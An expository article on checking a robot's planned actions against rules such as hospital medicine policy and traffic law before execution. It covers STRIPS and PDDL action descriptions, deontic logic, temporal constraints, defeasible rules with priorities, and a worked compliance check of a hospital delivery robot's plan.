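# Checking robot plans against norms through the preconditions and postconditions of actions

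## Actions, their conditions, and norms

A hospital delivery robot carries medicine from a cabinet to patients in their rooms. It follows a plan, a sequence of named actions that a program called the planner puts in order before the robot moves. Each action has a description, which lists the conditions that must hold before the robot can carry out the action and the conditions that will hold afterwards. If staff write the hospital's rules about medicine in the same vocabulary as these descriptions, another program can do a pre-execution check, comparing the plan with the rules before the robot sets off. The action descriptions come from automated planning, a field of artificial intelligence, and the treatment of rules comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with obligation, prohibition and permission.

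The robot has six actions. In the table, m stands for a medicine, p for a person, r for a room, and x and y for any two places.

| Action | Preconditions | Postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| unlock cabinet | robot at station; cabinet locked | cabinet not locked |
| take m into tray | robot at station; cabinet not locked; m in cabinet; tray empty | m in tray; m not in cabinet; tray not empty |
| lock cabinet | robot at station; cabinet not locked | cabinet locked |
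| go from x to y | robot at x | robot at y; robot not at x |
| check identity of p in r | robot at r; p in r | identity of p checked |
| hand m to p in r | robot at r; p in r; m in tray | p has m; m not in tray; tray empty |

An action description consists of the action's name, a list of preconditions and a list of postconditions. A precondition is something that must be true before the robot can carry out the action. A postcondition, which planning researchers also call an effect, is something listed as true after the action.

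Engineers describe the actions of working robots at about this level of detail. *RAIDER* (2025), a study of how robots can detect and recover from failed actions, gives three preconditions for picking up an object: the object is present, the robot is holding nothing, and the object's location is open if it can be opened. None of these preconditions concerns who owns the object.

### States and the transition rule

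A predicate is a named fact that can be true or false, such as "cabinet locked". A state is the set of facts that the planner treats as true at one moment. When the robot starts work, the state might be

{robot at station, cabinet locked, m in cabinet, tray empty, p in room 4}

Any predicate missing from the set counts as false, so nobody has to write down that the robot has not yet checked p's identity. However, if an engineer forgets to list "cabinet locked", the planner will treat the cabinet as unlocked.

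To predict the result of an action, the planner deletes from the state whatever the action makes false, adds whatever it makes true, and leaves the rest unchanged. Let pre⁺(a) be the predicates that must be true before action a, pre⁻(a) those that must be false, add(a) those that the action makes true and del(a) those that it makes false. The action is executable in state s if s contains all of pre⁺(a) and none of pre⁻(a). The next state is then

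s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where the backslash means "without". Unlocking the cabinet deletes "cabinet locked" from the starting state. Taking the medicine then deletes "m in cabinet" and "tray empty" and adds "m in tray", which leaves {robot at station, p in room 4, m in tray}. The patient is still in room 4 because neither action mentions the patient.

In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) introduced this scheme with a planner for robot research at the Stanford Research Institute. Their description of pushing an object from one place to another requires the robot and the object to be at the first place, deletes those two facts, and adds that both are at the second. An earlier technical note with the same title (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), written before the program was finished, explained why the rule leaves all other facts unchanged. Green's earlier planner needed an explicit axiom for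 each relation that an action does not affect, for instance that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Researchers call this the frame problem. Even the toy example of the hospital robot, with eight predicates and six actions, would need 38 such axioms, all of which the STRIPS convention makes unnecessary.

Today engineers usually write such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues designed it as a common notation for a planning competition (*PDDL*, 1998). Instead of listing deletions separately, engineers put "not" in front of whatever the action makes false. The last row of the table looks like this in PDDL.

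```
(:action hand-over
  :parameters (?m - medicine ?p - person ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (in ?p ?r) (in-tray ?m))
  :effect (and (has ?p ?m) (tray-empty)
               (not (in-tray ?m))))
```

PDDL has grown with later competitions, but most planners support only its STRIPS part or a small extension of it, according to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*. PDDL is still used on robots. For example, *EvoPlan* (2026), a planning system for mobile robots, takes the effects of its actions from a fixed PDDL file.

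The action descriptions have to cover whatever the norms will be about. Ghallab and colleagues open their manual with the example of a briefcase. Moving it also moves everything inside, and the description must declare this with a conditional effect, one that occurs only if some further condition is true. The hospital robot's "go" action has no conditional effect. After the robot drives to room 4, the state contains "m in tray" and "robot at room 4", but not which room the medicine m is in. This would not be enough to check a rule that kept certain drugs out of the children's ward. Someone would have to add a conditional effect to "go", or an axiom that derives the medicine's location from the robot's.

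### Prohibition, obligation and permission

A norm is a rule that prohibits, requires or permits an action or a state. It can come from law, hospital policy or custom. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) defines a prohibition as covering a situation or act that someone should avoid and whose occurrence is a violation. An obligation is violated when what it requires is left undone. Something is permitted when no obligation or prohibition rules it out.

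Logicians usually take obligation as the basic notion and define impermissibility and permissibility from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out. If O p means "it is obligatory that p", then p is impermissible when O ¬p holds and permissible otherwise. For example, forbidding the robot to leave is the same as obliging it not to leave.

The hospital gives its robot two norms. The first is that the cabinet must be locked before the robot leaves the station. In the table's terms, this forbids "go from station to y" in any state that lacks "cabinet locked". The second is that medicine may go only to a person whose identity the robot has checked. This forbids "hand m to p in r" in any state that lacks "identity of p checked". The second norm prohibits handovers, although "may go only to" makes it read like a permission.

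Neither norm obliges the robot to do anything, so a robot that stood at its station all night beside an unlocked cabinet would violate neither. If the hospital wants to rule this out, it also needs an obligation, such as to lock the cabinet after taking medicine out, and must specify how soon the robot has to do it.

The program also needs a rule for actions that no norm mentions, such as unlocking the cabinet. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) treats everything as permitted by default, with obligations and prohibitions as exceptions. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) use a policy language in which an action is strongly compliant if the policy explicitly permits it, non-compliant if the policy explicitly prohibits it, and underspecified if it does neither. Logicians treat "not permitted" as equivalent to "obliged not to", but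 in this language the first does not imply the second unless the policy's author adds rules to that effect. A policy can therefore declare an action both obligatory and not permitted in the same state, which Tummala and Inclezan regard as undesirable. For the hospital robot, the simpler convention of permission by default is enough, so an action or plan is compliant if it breaks none of the norms that the program checks it against.

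PDDL was meant to express the "physics" of a domain, and its manual calls a move of the briefcase "legal" only in the sense that its preconditions hold. But the original language also had something like norms in its optional safety constraints, such as that a software robot must not delete files without a backup on tape. These constraints had to be true at the end of the plan, though the plan could break one on the way if it repaired the damage. If "cabinet locked" were such a constraint, the robot could do its whole round with the cabinet unlocked and lock it on its return. ICAPS's *PDDL papers* records that the subset of PDDL for the 2000 competition left out safety constraints and other features that competitors had not used.

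### What the robot can do and what it may do

Preconditions determine whether the robot can carry out an action, while norms determine whether it is permitted to. Suppose the robot has taken the medicine and the cabinet is still unlocked. The only precondition of "Go from station to room 4" is that the robot is at the station, which is true. The action is therefore executable, and the transition rule gives a next state in which the robot is in room 4 and the cabinet is still unlocked. However, the action violates a norm because the robot leaves the cabinet unlocked. Conversely, no norm forbids taking medicine from a locked cabinet, but the robot cannot do it, so the rule gives no next state.

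Obligation differs from necessity in logic in the same way. If p is necessary, it is true, but p can be obligatory and still be false because people and robots break obligations. A model of norms therefore has to include the transitions that the norms forbid.

Research on planning has many examples of plans that can be executed but violate norms. Tummala and Inclezan describe a self-driving agent on a small street grid that looks for the shortest plan and ignores the traffic rules. It finds several plans of equal length, including one in which it fails to stop for pedestrians who are crossing and another in which it enters a "Do not enter" street and later drives at 65 mph where the limit is 45. The car can execute every step of these plans. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, one joint action sends two office robots into an office that a third is just leaving. The action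 meets the technical conditions for joint execution, but a norm against entering an occupied office forbids it because the third robot is still inside when the others set out.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, built the distinction into a robot that takes spoken commands. Before accepting a command, the robot should be able to answer five questions: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether doing so would violate a norm. In their demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands at an edge and a person tells it to walk forward. The action script switches on the sonar, finds no support ahead and reports the goal as failed, so the robot declines. When the person repeats the command, a rule about harm blocks it before the robot tries to move. Then the person promises to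 catch the robot, and it walks forward. The same hazard appears first as a failed condition for acting and then as a rule against acting, so designers have some freedom in which of the two they use to represent it.

Whether a rule is written as a norm or as a precondition matters because people can suspend a norm but not a physical limit. If the hospital added "cabinet locked" to the preconditions of "go", the planner would never propose leaving the cabinet unlocked. But the description would be wrong about what the robot can do, and in a fire the staff could not suspend the rule without rewriting the description of the robot's abilities.

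The distinction between normative and physical obstacles also matters for what the robot tells people. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, consider a robot that someone has asked to fetch a colleague's backpack in order to break into the laptop inside. The request is wrong, and the robot's arms are too weak to carry the bag. If the robot mentions only its arms, people may think that a stronger robot would have agreed. The experiment varied the two kinds of obstacle independently. The robot was to push a cup onto a person called Gabbie, drop it on her or throw it at her, and the cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. From the responses that participants preferred, Hanson and colleagues conclude that a robot should consistently give the normative reason when it refuses, and that whether to add the physical one depends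 on the context. A program can give the right reason only if its designers have stored the two kinds of reason separately.

The proposal is to declare the conditions of every action, predict the states that a plan will produce, and test each action and state against the norms before the robot moves. The program starts from the current state and applies the transition rule once per action. If it finds a violation, the robot stays where it is. The test is the same whether a person, a planner or a language model wrote the plan. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version for robots that receive commands in ordinary language in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. They count a command as operationally safe if none of the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that its plan produces is a foreseeable hazardous situation. Their system draws up a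 contract for each task it authorizes, consisting of invariants (conditions that must hold in every state), guards (conditions that must hold before a particular action) and abort conditions. Both of the hospital's norms would be guards.

The prediction is based on the descriptions of actions, so it can differ from what happens when the robot acts. Fikes and Nilsson distinguished an operator, which the planner applies to a model, from the routine that moves the robot. When the planner applies "lock cabinet", it adds "cabinet locked" to the state because an engineer listed that fact as a postcondition, even if the bolt has jammed. *EvoPlan*'s executor tests an action's preconditions and the safety of the route, sends the robot off, and then asserts the effects declared in the PDDL file without certifying them for each skill. The action scripts in *Can you do this?* (2020), a study of robots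 that assess their own abilities, have separate postconditions for success and failure, while the plain STRIPS form has only those for success. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves that a rover under its execution algorithm starts an action it cannot undo only when the preconditions are true in the physical world, whichever planner proposed the action. But the proof assumes that sensing yields true values and that an action changes nothing outside its declared effects. In a hospital, a nurse can unlock the cabinet a minute after the robot has locked it, the person in the bed in room 4 may have arrived that morning, and whoever wrote the descriptions may have left out a relevant condition.

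## Four ways to state a norm over planned actions

The hospital requires the cabinet to be locked before the robot leaves the station. Someone has to write this rule in a formal notation before a program can test a plan against it. An engineer can add the rule to the preconditions of an action, describe the states that it forbids, constrain the whole sequence of states, or keep it in a separate set of rules with priorities. All four methods accept a plan in which the robot locks the cabinet and then leaves. They differ in how they handle exceptions and deadlines, and in what should happen after a violation.

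### An extra precondition

The simplest way is to invent a predicate, "permission granted", and add it to the preconditions of "go from station to y". Locking the cabinet makes the predicate true and unlocking it makes the predicate false. After the robot takes the medicine, the predicate is false, so "go" is not executable and the planner has to insert "lock cabinet" first. Any planner that can read the action table will enforce the rule. Staff could also grant permission by hand, for instance during a fire. The lunar rover study also treats permission from the ground as a precondition.

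However, the planner can no longer distinguish an impossible action from a forbidden one. If the bolt is broken and nobody grants permission, the planner reports that no plan exists, just as it would if the medicine were missing. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, give this as the reason deontic logic became the dominant tool for modelling norms. Other methods usually exclude illegal behaviour from the problem specification, so they cannot describe behaviour that is illegal but possible.

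A precondition cannot express an obligation, because it can only stop the planner from using an action, not make it add one. If the hospital wants the cabinet locked by the end of the shift, the engineer has to put that condition into the goal, because it does not belong to any action in the table. If the robot is already in the corridor with the cabinet open, it has passed the only point at which the precondition applied.

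Planning researchers might reply that a program can translate a problem with norms into one without them, whose solutions all comply with the original norms. *The Goal after Tomorrow* (Pardo and Straßer, 2024) discusses this reply. But even where such a translation exists, the translated problem contains only a goal, so a program working from it alone cannot identify the rule behind a refusal.

### A forbidden state

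Pardo and Straßer write a norm as a pair (p, q), meaning that q is required if p is true. A state violates the norm if p is true and q is false. The cabinet norm becomes (robot away from station, cabinet locked), which forbids any state where the robot is away from the station and the cabinet is unlocked. If a plan has the robot drive to room 4 with the cabinet unlocked, the predicted state violates the norm, so the program can reject the plan even though every action in it is executable.

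The program has to test predicted states because some norms come into force only as a result of the plan. In Pardo and Straßer's example, an agent wants to meet a friend at a party and accepts a norm that anyone at a party should have brought snacks. At home the norm does not yet apply, so the agent's only goal is to meet the friend, and it may go straight to the party. On arrival it acquires the goal of having snacks, but by then the shops are closed. It has violated the norm, although it could have complied by buying snacks first. An agent that simulates the plan before setting out can detect the violation in time to avoid it.

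John-Jules Meyer turned the idea of a forbidden state into a logic of actions in 1988. He used dynamic logic, which describes what is true after an action, and in which [α]φ means "after every execution of α, φ is true". As Meyer recounts in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), he added a proposition V for "a violation has occurred" and defined the three deontic notions from it:

- Fα = [α]V: an action is forbidden if doing it always leads to a violation state.
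- Pα = ¬Fα: an action is permitted if it is not forbidden.
- Oα = F(not-α): an action is obligatory if not doing it is forbidden.

Let V be true exactly when the robot is away from the station and the cabinet is unlocked. Leaving is then forbidden while the cabinet is unlocked and permitted once the robot has locked it. Locking the cabinet is still not obligatory. In Meyer's semantics, not doing an action means taking any next step that does not include it. If the robot waits beside the unlocked cabinet, V remains false, so not locking is permitted. If the hospital changed V so that waiting also led to a violation, the robot would have to lock the cabinet in the next step, because the definition cannot express a deadline.

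The word "always" matters when an action can turn out in more than one way. If the bolt fails to catch one time in fifty, locking the cabinet and leaving does not always lead to V, so it is permitted. Anglberger, in *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics*, also considers a stricter definition, which forbids an action if at least one execution leads to a violation. Under that definition, the robot could never leave the station after opening the cabinet. Anglberger calls both definitions somewhat coarse-grained. In standard dynamic logic, the first definition also forbids any action that cannot be carried out, because it is trivially true that all its executions lead to V. A program that uses this definition should therefore test the preconditions first.

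Ron van der Meyden objected that Meyer's definition considers only the state at the end of a sequence of actions. Under this definition, if it is permitted to open a door after killing the president, it is permitted to kill the president and open the door. Similarly, the hospital robot could drive to room 4 with the cabinet open and return to the station. V is false at the end, so the round trip is permitted. The safety constraints of the original PDDL also applied only to the final state. Van der Meyden instead marked each transition as permitted or not and counted a sequence as permitted only if all its transitions are. Sergot and Craven later marked states as well as transitions, and required that any transition from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one be unacceptable.

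Meyer's definition also causes a problem after a violation. *Dynamic deontic logic and its paradoxes* (2009) attributes to his logic the theorem that once someone has done a forbidden action, every further action is forbidden. A robot that had left the cabinet open would be forbidden even to drive back. According to Meyer, the theorem follows only if one can freely substitute equivalent descriptions of actions, which his system does not allow. But he accepts that an action counts as forbidden if it leaves an existing violation in place, as checking the patient's identity does while the cabinet is open. Later work that he describes compares V before and after the action. By that comparison, leaving with the cabinet open makes things worse, checking the patient's identity changes nothing, and driving back to the station removes the violation.

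A forbidden state also does not specify who brought it about. If a nurse unlocks the cabinet while the robot is in room 4, the state is forbidden although the robot has done nothing wrong. The identity norm has the same problem if it is written as the forbidden state "p has m and the identity of p is not checked", which is also true of a patient who got the medicine from a nurse that morning. Logicians distinguish between what ought to be and what ought to be done, and Meyer reports work that makes it plausible that the first cannot be reduced to the second.

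### A constraint on the whole sequence

Van der Meyden's objection does not arise if the program tests every state that the plan passes through. PDDL3, a later version of the planning language, has a field for constraints of this kind. The cabinet norm would be

```
(:constraints
  (always (or (robot-at station)
              (cabinet-locked))))
```

The constraint is that in every state of the plan, from the starting state to the last one, the robot is at the station or the cabinet is locked. This rules out the round trip because the state in room 4 breaks the constraint, whatever happens later.

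Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, use a formula of the same type to state that no block may ever be on top of a fragile one. They wrote constraints for four standard planning domains, such as that a ferry must never be overloaded and that a worker must tighten the foundation nuts before the upper ones. A PDDL3 planner then solved the constrained problems, and the validator VAL checked each solution against both the preconditions of its actions and the constraints. The file lists the two kinds of condition separately, so a program can report which kind a plan has broken.

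Other operators concern order and time. With "sometime-before", the identity norm requires that if p ever has m, the robot must have checked p's identity in an earlier state. With "always-within", the hospital can state its missing obligation to lock the cabinet again within five minutes whenever it is unlocked. But the planner then needs to know how long each action takes, which the table of actions does not include.

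Temporal logic expresses similar constraints outside PDDL. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes how Rizaldi wrote the overtaking sections of the German road traffic regulations in linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe a single line of successive states. The result was verified in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Pardo and Straßer note that planning with temporal goals also solves their party example, but that nobody had yet explored how to derive such goals from norms. In the hospital, too, someone has to translate the English rule into the formula by hand.

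A constraint of this kind only divides plans into those that satisfy it and those that do not. PDDL3 also has preferences, which a plan may break for a penalty. But a penalty does not specify what the robot should do after it has broken a rule, and it does not express permission. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argues that a formalism without permission cannot represent the vast majority of real legal norms, and that adding permission to linear temporal logic in the obvious way leads to a paradox.

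Suppose the hospital accepts a call to the pharmacy as making up for an open cabinet. A run in which the robot leaves the cabinet open and then calls is now legal, though less than ideal. If "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state", the robot is therefore permitted to leave the cabinet open, which the hospital never intended. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* shows that this paradox also occurs in standard deontic logic, so temporal logic is not its only source. A program that only rejects plans can avoid the problem because it never has to derive a permission, but avoiding it is harder for a program that has to handle exceptions, since an exception is often a permission.

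### A separate layer of rules with priorities

Defeasible deontic logic was designed for rules with exceptions. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) defines a theory in this logic as a set of facts, a set of rules and a priority relation between rules. If the conditions of a strict rule are true, its conclusion always follows. If the conditions of a defeasible rule are true, its conclusion follows unless a conflicting rule of higher priority also applies. The arrow ⇒O introduces an obligation and ⇒P a permission. The sign ⊗ between two obligations means that the second takes effect if the first is violated.

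The hospital's norm, with an exception for fires, might look like this:

```
r1: robot_away              ⇒O  cabinet_locked ⊗ pharmacy_alerted
r2: robot_away, fire_alarm  ⇒P  ¬cabinet_locked
r2 > r1
```

On an ordinary day only r1 applies, so the cabinet must be locked while the robot is away. If the robot has left it open, the robot must alert the pharmacy. When the fire alarm sounds, r2 also applies and defeats r1 because r2 has priority. The open cabinet is then not a violation, so the robot doesn't have to alert the pharmacy. Waldner and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm rules of the same form. The arm must not push a cube into the centre cell of a grid, but a green sign permits it to. If the cube is in the cell without permission, the arm must move it out.

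The duty to alert the pharmacy is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because someone has violated another norm. Ordinary examples are easy to understand, such as apologizing after breaking a promise, but standard deontic logic cannot represent them in the obvious way. Suppose that:

1. The robot ought to lock the cabinet.
2. It ought to be that if the robot locks the cabinet, it does not alert the pharmacy.
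3. If the robot does not lock the cabinet, it ought to alert the pharmacy.
4. The robot does not lock the cabinet.

Sentences 1 and 2 imply that the robot ought not to alert the pharmacy, while 3 and 4 imply that it ought to. Standard deontic logic rules out such conflicts, so the four sentences are inconsistent in it, although a pharmacist would see nothing wrong with them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the proposed solutions into five categories, some of which change the logic of actions or add time. Meyer's solution uses a separate violation proposition for each norm, so that the program can distinguish a robot that has failed to lock the cabinet from one that has also failed to report it. Defeasible deontic logic uses the ⊗ sign to order the two obligations.

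The policy language in *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems* (Gelfond and Lobo, 2008) stays closer to the table of actions because its conditions use the same vocabulary as the action descriptions. Its rules use the predicates "permitted" and "obl" (obligatory). The word "normally" marks a rule as defeasible, and "prefer" gives one defeasible rule priority over another. Strict rules defeat any defeasible rules they conflict with.

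```
d1: normally ¬permitted(go(station, Y)) if ¬cabinet_locked
d2: normally permitted(go(station, Y)) if fire_alarm
prefer(d2, d1)
```

These rules concern the act of leaving, not the resulting state, so the robot does not violate them if a nurse unlocks the cabinet later. According to *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), the main difference from classical deontic logic is that norms are predicates over actions and states, and a program can reason about them together with causes, time and exceptions. To determine what the policy implies in a given state, the program translates both into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver computes the consistent sets of conclusions.

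If the author forgot the last line, there would be two such sets during a fire, one in which the robot may leave and one in which it may not. Tummala and Inclezan treat such ambiguity as a sign of a mistake in the policy. The language also has no deadlines. An obligation to lock the cabinet applies to the step the robot takes in the current state. *APIA* (2021), a design for agents that follow such policies, notes that the language does not define compliance with obligations over a sequence of states. The hospital would still need a temporal constraint for the five-minute rule.

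Traffic law shows why it is useful to state exceptions and priorities. A rule against overtaking on the left, except on multi-lane roads, becomes a prohibition, a permission that applies on multi-lane roads, and a priority of the permission over the prohibition. Manas and Paschke write in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* that vehicles sometimes have to breach an existing rule to drive safely. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic. Their framework, presented in full in *Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers* (2024), checks a vehicle's behaviour against the rules that already apply to human drivers. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* reports that Bhuiyan tested the encoded rules by simulating overtaking scenarios and checking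 whether the system could correctly determine if it was safe to overtake.

Vague terms also need interpretation, which priorities do not provide. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) point to expressions in the Queensland rules such as "clear view", "approaching traffic" and "safely overtake", which a vehicle can hardly follow without an added interpretation. A distance in metres could replace "clear view", but the law does not specify one. Simulated scenarios test whether the rules work together under the chosen interpretation, but they do not test whether a court would choose the same one. In the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023), Westhofen and colleagues call this the congruence problem. They encountered it while formalizing part of the German road traffic act, where the system's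 interpretation of each rule had to match the legal one.

Sometimes every available plan breaks a rule. Tummala and Inclezan therefore extended Gelfond and Lobo's language with penalties of one to three points. In their street grid, a plan in which the car enters the "Do not enter" street and later speeds gets three points for each violation. The program can now rank that plan below the same route at the legal speed, whereas the earlier version treated the two as equally good. But failing to stop for pedestrians carries the same three-point penalty as entering the street, so Tummala and Inclezan refine that penalty. They leave the actual numbers to experts in ethics and traffic regulation.

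### Permitted or forbidden by default

So far, any action that the hospital's two norms do not mention, such as driving from room 4 to room 5, has counted as permitted. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) uses Gelfond and Lobo's notion of weak compliance, which matches this default. An action is weakly compliant unless the policy implies that it is not permitted, so an action that the policy does not mention is weakly compliant. Under strong compliance, the hospital would forbid any action it had not explicitly permitted.

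If actions are permitted by default, a forgotten prohibition lets a harmful plan through, and nobody may notice until the harm is done. Forbidding actions by default makes omissions easier to notice, because a forgotten permission stops a harmless plan and staff see at once that the robot isn't working. However, this stricter default requires the policy's author to write much more. Under it, the hospital robot could not do anything with its two present norms, since neither explicitly permits an action.

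Tummala and Inclezan describe two intermediate options, the "safe" and "normal" modes of behaviour that Harders and Inclezan introduced earlier. Both modes rule out prohibited actions but allow some actions that the policy does not mention. In the safe mode, the planner looks first for plans with the highest share of explicitly permitted actions and then for short ones. In the normal mode, it looks for short plans first.

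The default can also differ from one action to another, as it already does in the hospital's norms. The robot may hand over medicine only after an identity check, but it may drive anywhere unless the cabinet is open. This division seems reasonable, because the hospital can list the conditions for handing over medicine much more easily than every corridor the robot may use.

### From roles to particular robots

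Hospital rules concern couriers, patients and drug stores, and rarely mention a particular machine. The hospital should not have to rewrite them whenever it buys a new robot. Tomic and colleagues separate rules from particular machines with an "institution", which consists of roles, acts, artifacts and norms. Their example is football, which has a goalkeeper (a role), defending (an act) and a goal (an artifact). The same institution applies to children playing in a meadow with two trees for goalposts and to robots playing on a marked field.

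The cabinet norm could be written for an institution as

before((courier, secures, drug store), (courier, leaves, station))

A grounding then connects each abstract term to something in the hospital. The delivery robot has the role of courier, "lock cabinet" is a way of securing, "go from station to y" is a way of leaving, and the cabinet is the drug store. Another hospital could keep the same norm but connect "secures" to a robot's action of pulling down a shutter. Each agent has only one role, but the same behaviour can count as several acts.

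Before checking any plan, the program can test whether the grounding is admissible. The number of agents in each role must be within the institution's limits. For every obligation of a role, each agent in that role must also be able to carry out at least one suitable behaviour with at least one suitable object. If couriers must secure the drug store, a robot without an arm cannot be a courier. Role assignment therefore distinguishes between what an agent is unable to do and what it is not permitted to do.

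To check the plan, Tomic and colleagues define a norm's meaning as the set of all state sequences that satisfy it. A plan complies if the sequence it produces belongs to the set for every norm. They express this check as a constraint satisfaction problem, which has a solution exactly when the sequence complies. To keep the computation manageable, they assume that each property stays constant for a stretch of time, so the program can test whole intervals rather than every moment.

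The definitions need care. Tomic and colleagues, for example, define "before" to mean that if both acts occur, the first must come earlier than the second. A robot that leaves without locking the cabinet satisfies this, because one act is missing. To rule this out, the hospital would have to add a "must" norm, but Tomic and colleagues' basic version of "must" requires the act only once in the whole sequence. A robot that makes two correct rounds in one day also breaks the "before" norm, read literally, because it locks the cabinet for the second round after leaving on the first. For a robot that makes repeated deliveries, the PDDL3 formula above is closer to what the hospital means.

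Tomic and colleagues compare grounding to the philosopher John Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as money. Deciding what counts as what is partly a matter of interpreting the norm, and more than one answer may be reasonable. Waldner and colleagues found that their rule about a forbidden cell could apply to the centre of the cube or to its whole footprint. In the hospital, an engineer might connect "secures" to a behaviour that pushes the cabinet door shut without turning the lock. The program would then approve every plan in which the robot closes the door, although the pharmacist who wrote the rule meant the cabinet to be locked.

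## Checking a plan step by step before execution

Whichever notation the hospital uses for its norms, the checking program needs the initial state s₀, the plan as a list of actions, and the set of norms. It goes through the plan in order and predicts the state after each action.

1. Make s₀ the current state s. Test it against the norms that forbid states and against the sequence constraints.
2. Take the next action a and test its preconditions in s. If one is false, stop and report that the plan is not executable at this step.
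3. Test the prohibitions on a in s. If one applies, record the norm and the step.
4. Predict the next state, s′, with the transition rule.
5. Test s′ against the norms that forbid states, and record any violation.
6. Update the sequence constraints and the list of open obligations. Add obligations that have just come into force and remove those that the robot has just met. Record a violation if a deadline has passed or if no later action could satisfy a constraint.
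7. Make s′ the current state. If any actions remain, go back to step 2.
8. Record every constraint or obligation that is still unmet as a violation. If the record is empty, the plan is compliant.

The validator VAL covers the preconditions and sequence constraints in this way, while Obi and colleagues' safety gate uses a solver.

The program stops at a false precondition because the transition rule then gives no next state. After a norm violation there is a next state, so the program can continue and report everything wrong with the plan at once. It also has to continue if the norms include contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a robot that has left the cabinet open must alert the pharmacy, so the program has to check whether the rest of the plan includes that call.

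Steps 6 and 8 distinguish what Krzisch and Meneguzzi, in *Planning in a Normative System*, call "absolute" and "current" violations. A violation is absolute if no continuation of the plan could be compliant, for example when something that may be true at most once has been true twice. It is current if a continuation could still correct it. If something must be true at some point and has not been true yet, the violation is current, and it counts only if the plan ends with the requirement still unmet.

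A plan may end while an obligation is still open but not yet overdue, so the procedure needs a rule for counting it. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) model norms in which one action triggers a requirement or ban on another, with a deadline that runs from the end of the triggering action. They assume that every deadline falls before the end of the plan, but note that one could instead count all pending norms as complied with, or all as violated. The procedure above counts them as violated. Otherwise the robot could escape a duty to lock the cabinet within five minutes by following a plan that ended after three minutes.

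Shams and colleagues also create a new instance of a norm, with its own deadline, each time the triggering action occurs. A robot that makes two correct rounds in a day then has two duties to lock the cabinet and meets both. Tomic and colleagues' "before" norm, read literally, would count the second round as a violation. The designer must also decide whether an action has to finish by the deadline or only start before it. Locking a cabinet has to finish by the deadline, because its postcondition becomes true only when the action ends.

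### The hospital robot's plan

Suppose the goal is for patient p to have medicine m, and the planner proposes four actions: unlock the cabinet, take m, go to room 4, and hand m to p. The starting state is the one given earlier.

The first two actions are executable, no norm mentions them, and they lead to the state {robot at station, m in tray, p in room 4}.

The third action, "go from station to room 4", is also executable, but the cabinet is still unlocked, so the program records a violation of the first norm at step 3. It then predicts the state {robot at room 4, m in tray, p in room 4}. All three preconditions of the handover are true in this state, but "identity of p checked" is missing, so the program records a violation of the second norm at step 4. The plan is executable and achieves its goal, but it breaks both of the hospital's norms.

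Two more actions repair it. The robot locks the cabinet before leaving and checks p's identity before handing over the medicine.

| Step | Action | Predicted state after the action | Norm that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | robot at station; cabinet locked; m in cabinet; tray empty; p in room 4 | none |
| 1 | unlock cabinet | robot at station; m in cabinet; tray empty; p in room 4 | none |
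| 2 | take m into tray | robot at station; m in tray; p in room 4 | none |
| 3 | lock cabinet | robot at station; cabinet locked; m in tray; p in room 4 | none |
| 4 | go from station to room 4 | robot at room 4; cabinet locked; m in tray; p in room 4 | cabinet must be locked: true after step 3 |
| 5 | check identity of p in room 4 | robot at room 4; cabinet locked; m in tray; p in room 4; identity of p checked | none |
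| 6 | hand m to p in room 4 | robot at room 4; cabinet locked; tray empty; p in room 4; identity of p checked; p has m | identity must be checked: true after step 5 |

The program tests each norm in the state before the action, so it checks the fourth action against the state in row 3 and the sixth against the state in row 5. The six actions have 720 possible orders, but the robot can execute only two of them from this starting state. In one of these, the robot hands over the medicine before checking the patient's identity, so only the other complies with the norms.

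### What the check costs

The program tests each action against each norm at most twice, so the number of tests grows with the length of the plan multiplied by the number of norms. Six actions and two norms require at most 24 tests. A norm about all patients and all medicines adds little work. With 50 patients and 200 medicines it has 10,000 instances, but the action "hand m to p" names one patient and one medicine, so the program has to test only the instance for that pair.

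Finding a compliant plan is much harder than checking one. If ten actions are executable in every state, there are a million sequences of six actions, and each additional step multiplies that number by ten. Good planners avoid examining most of these sequences, but no known method avoids enough of them in every case. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

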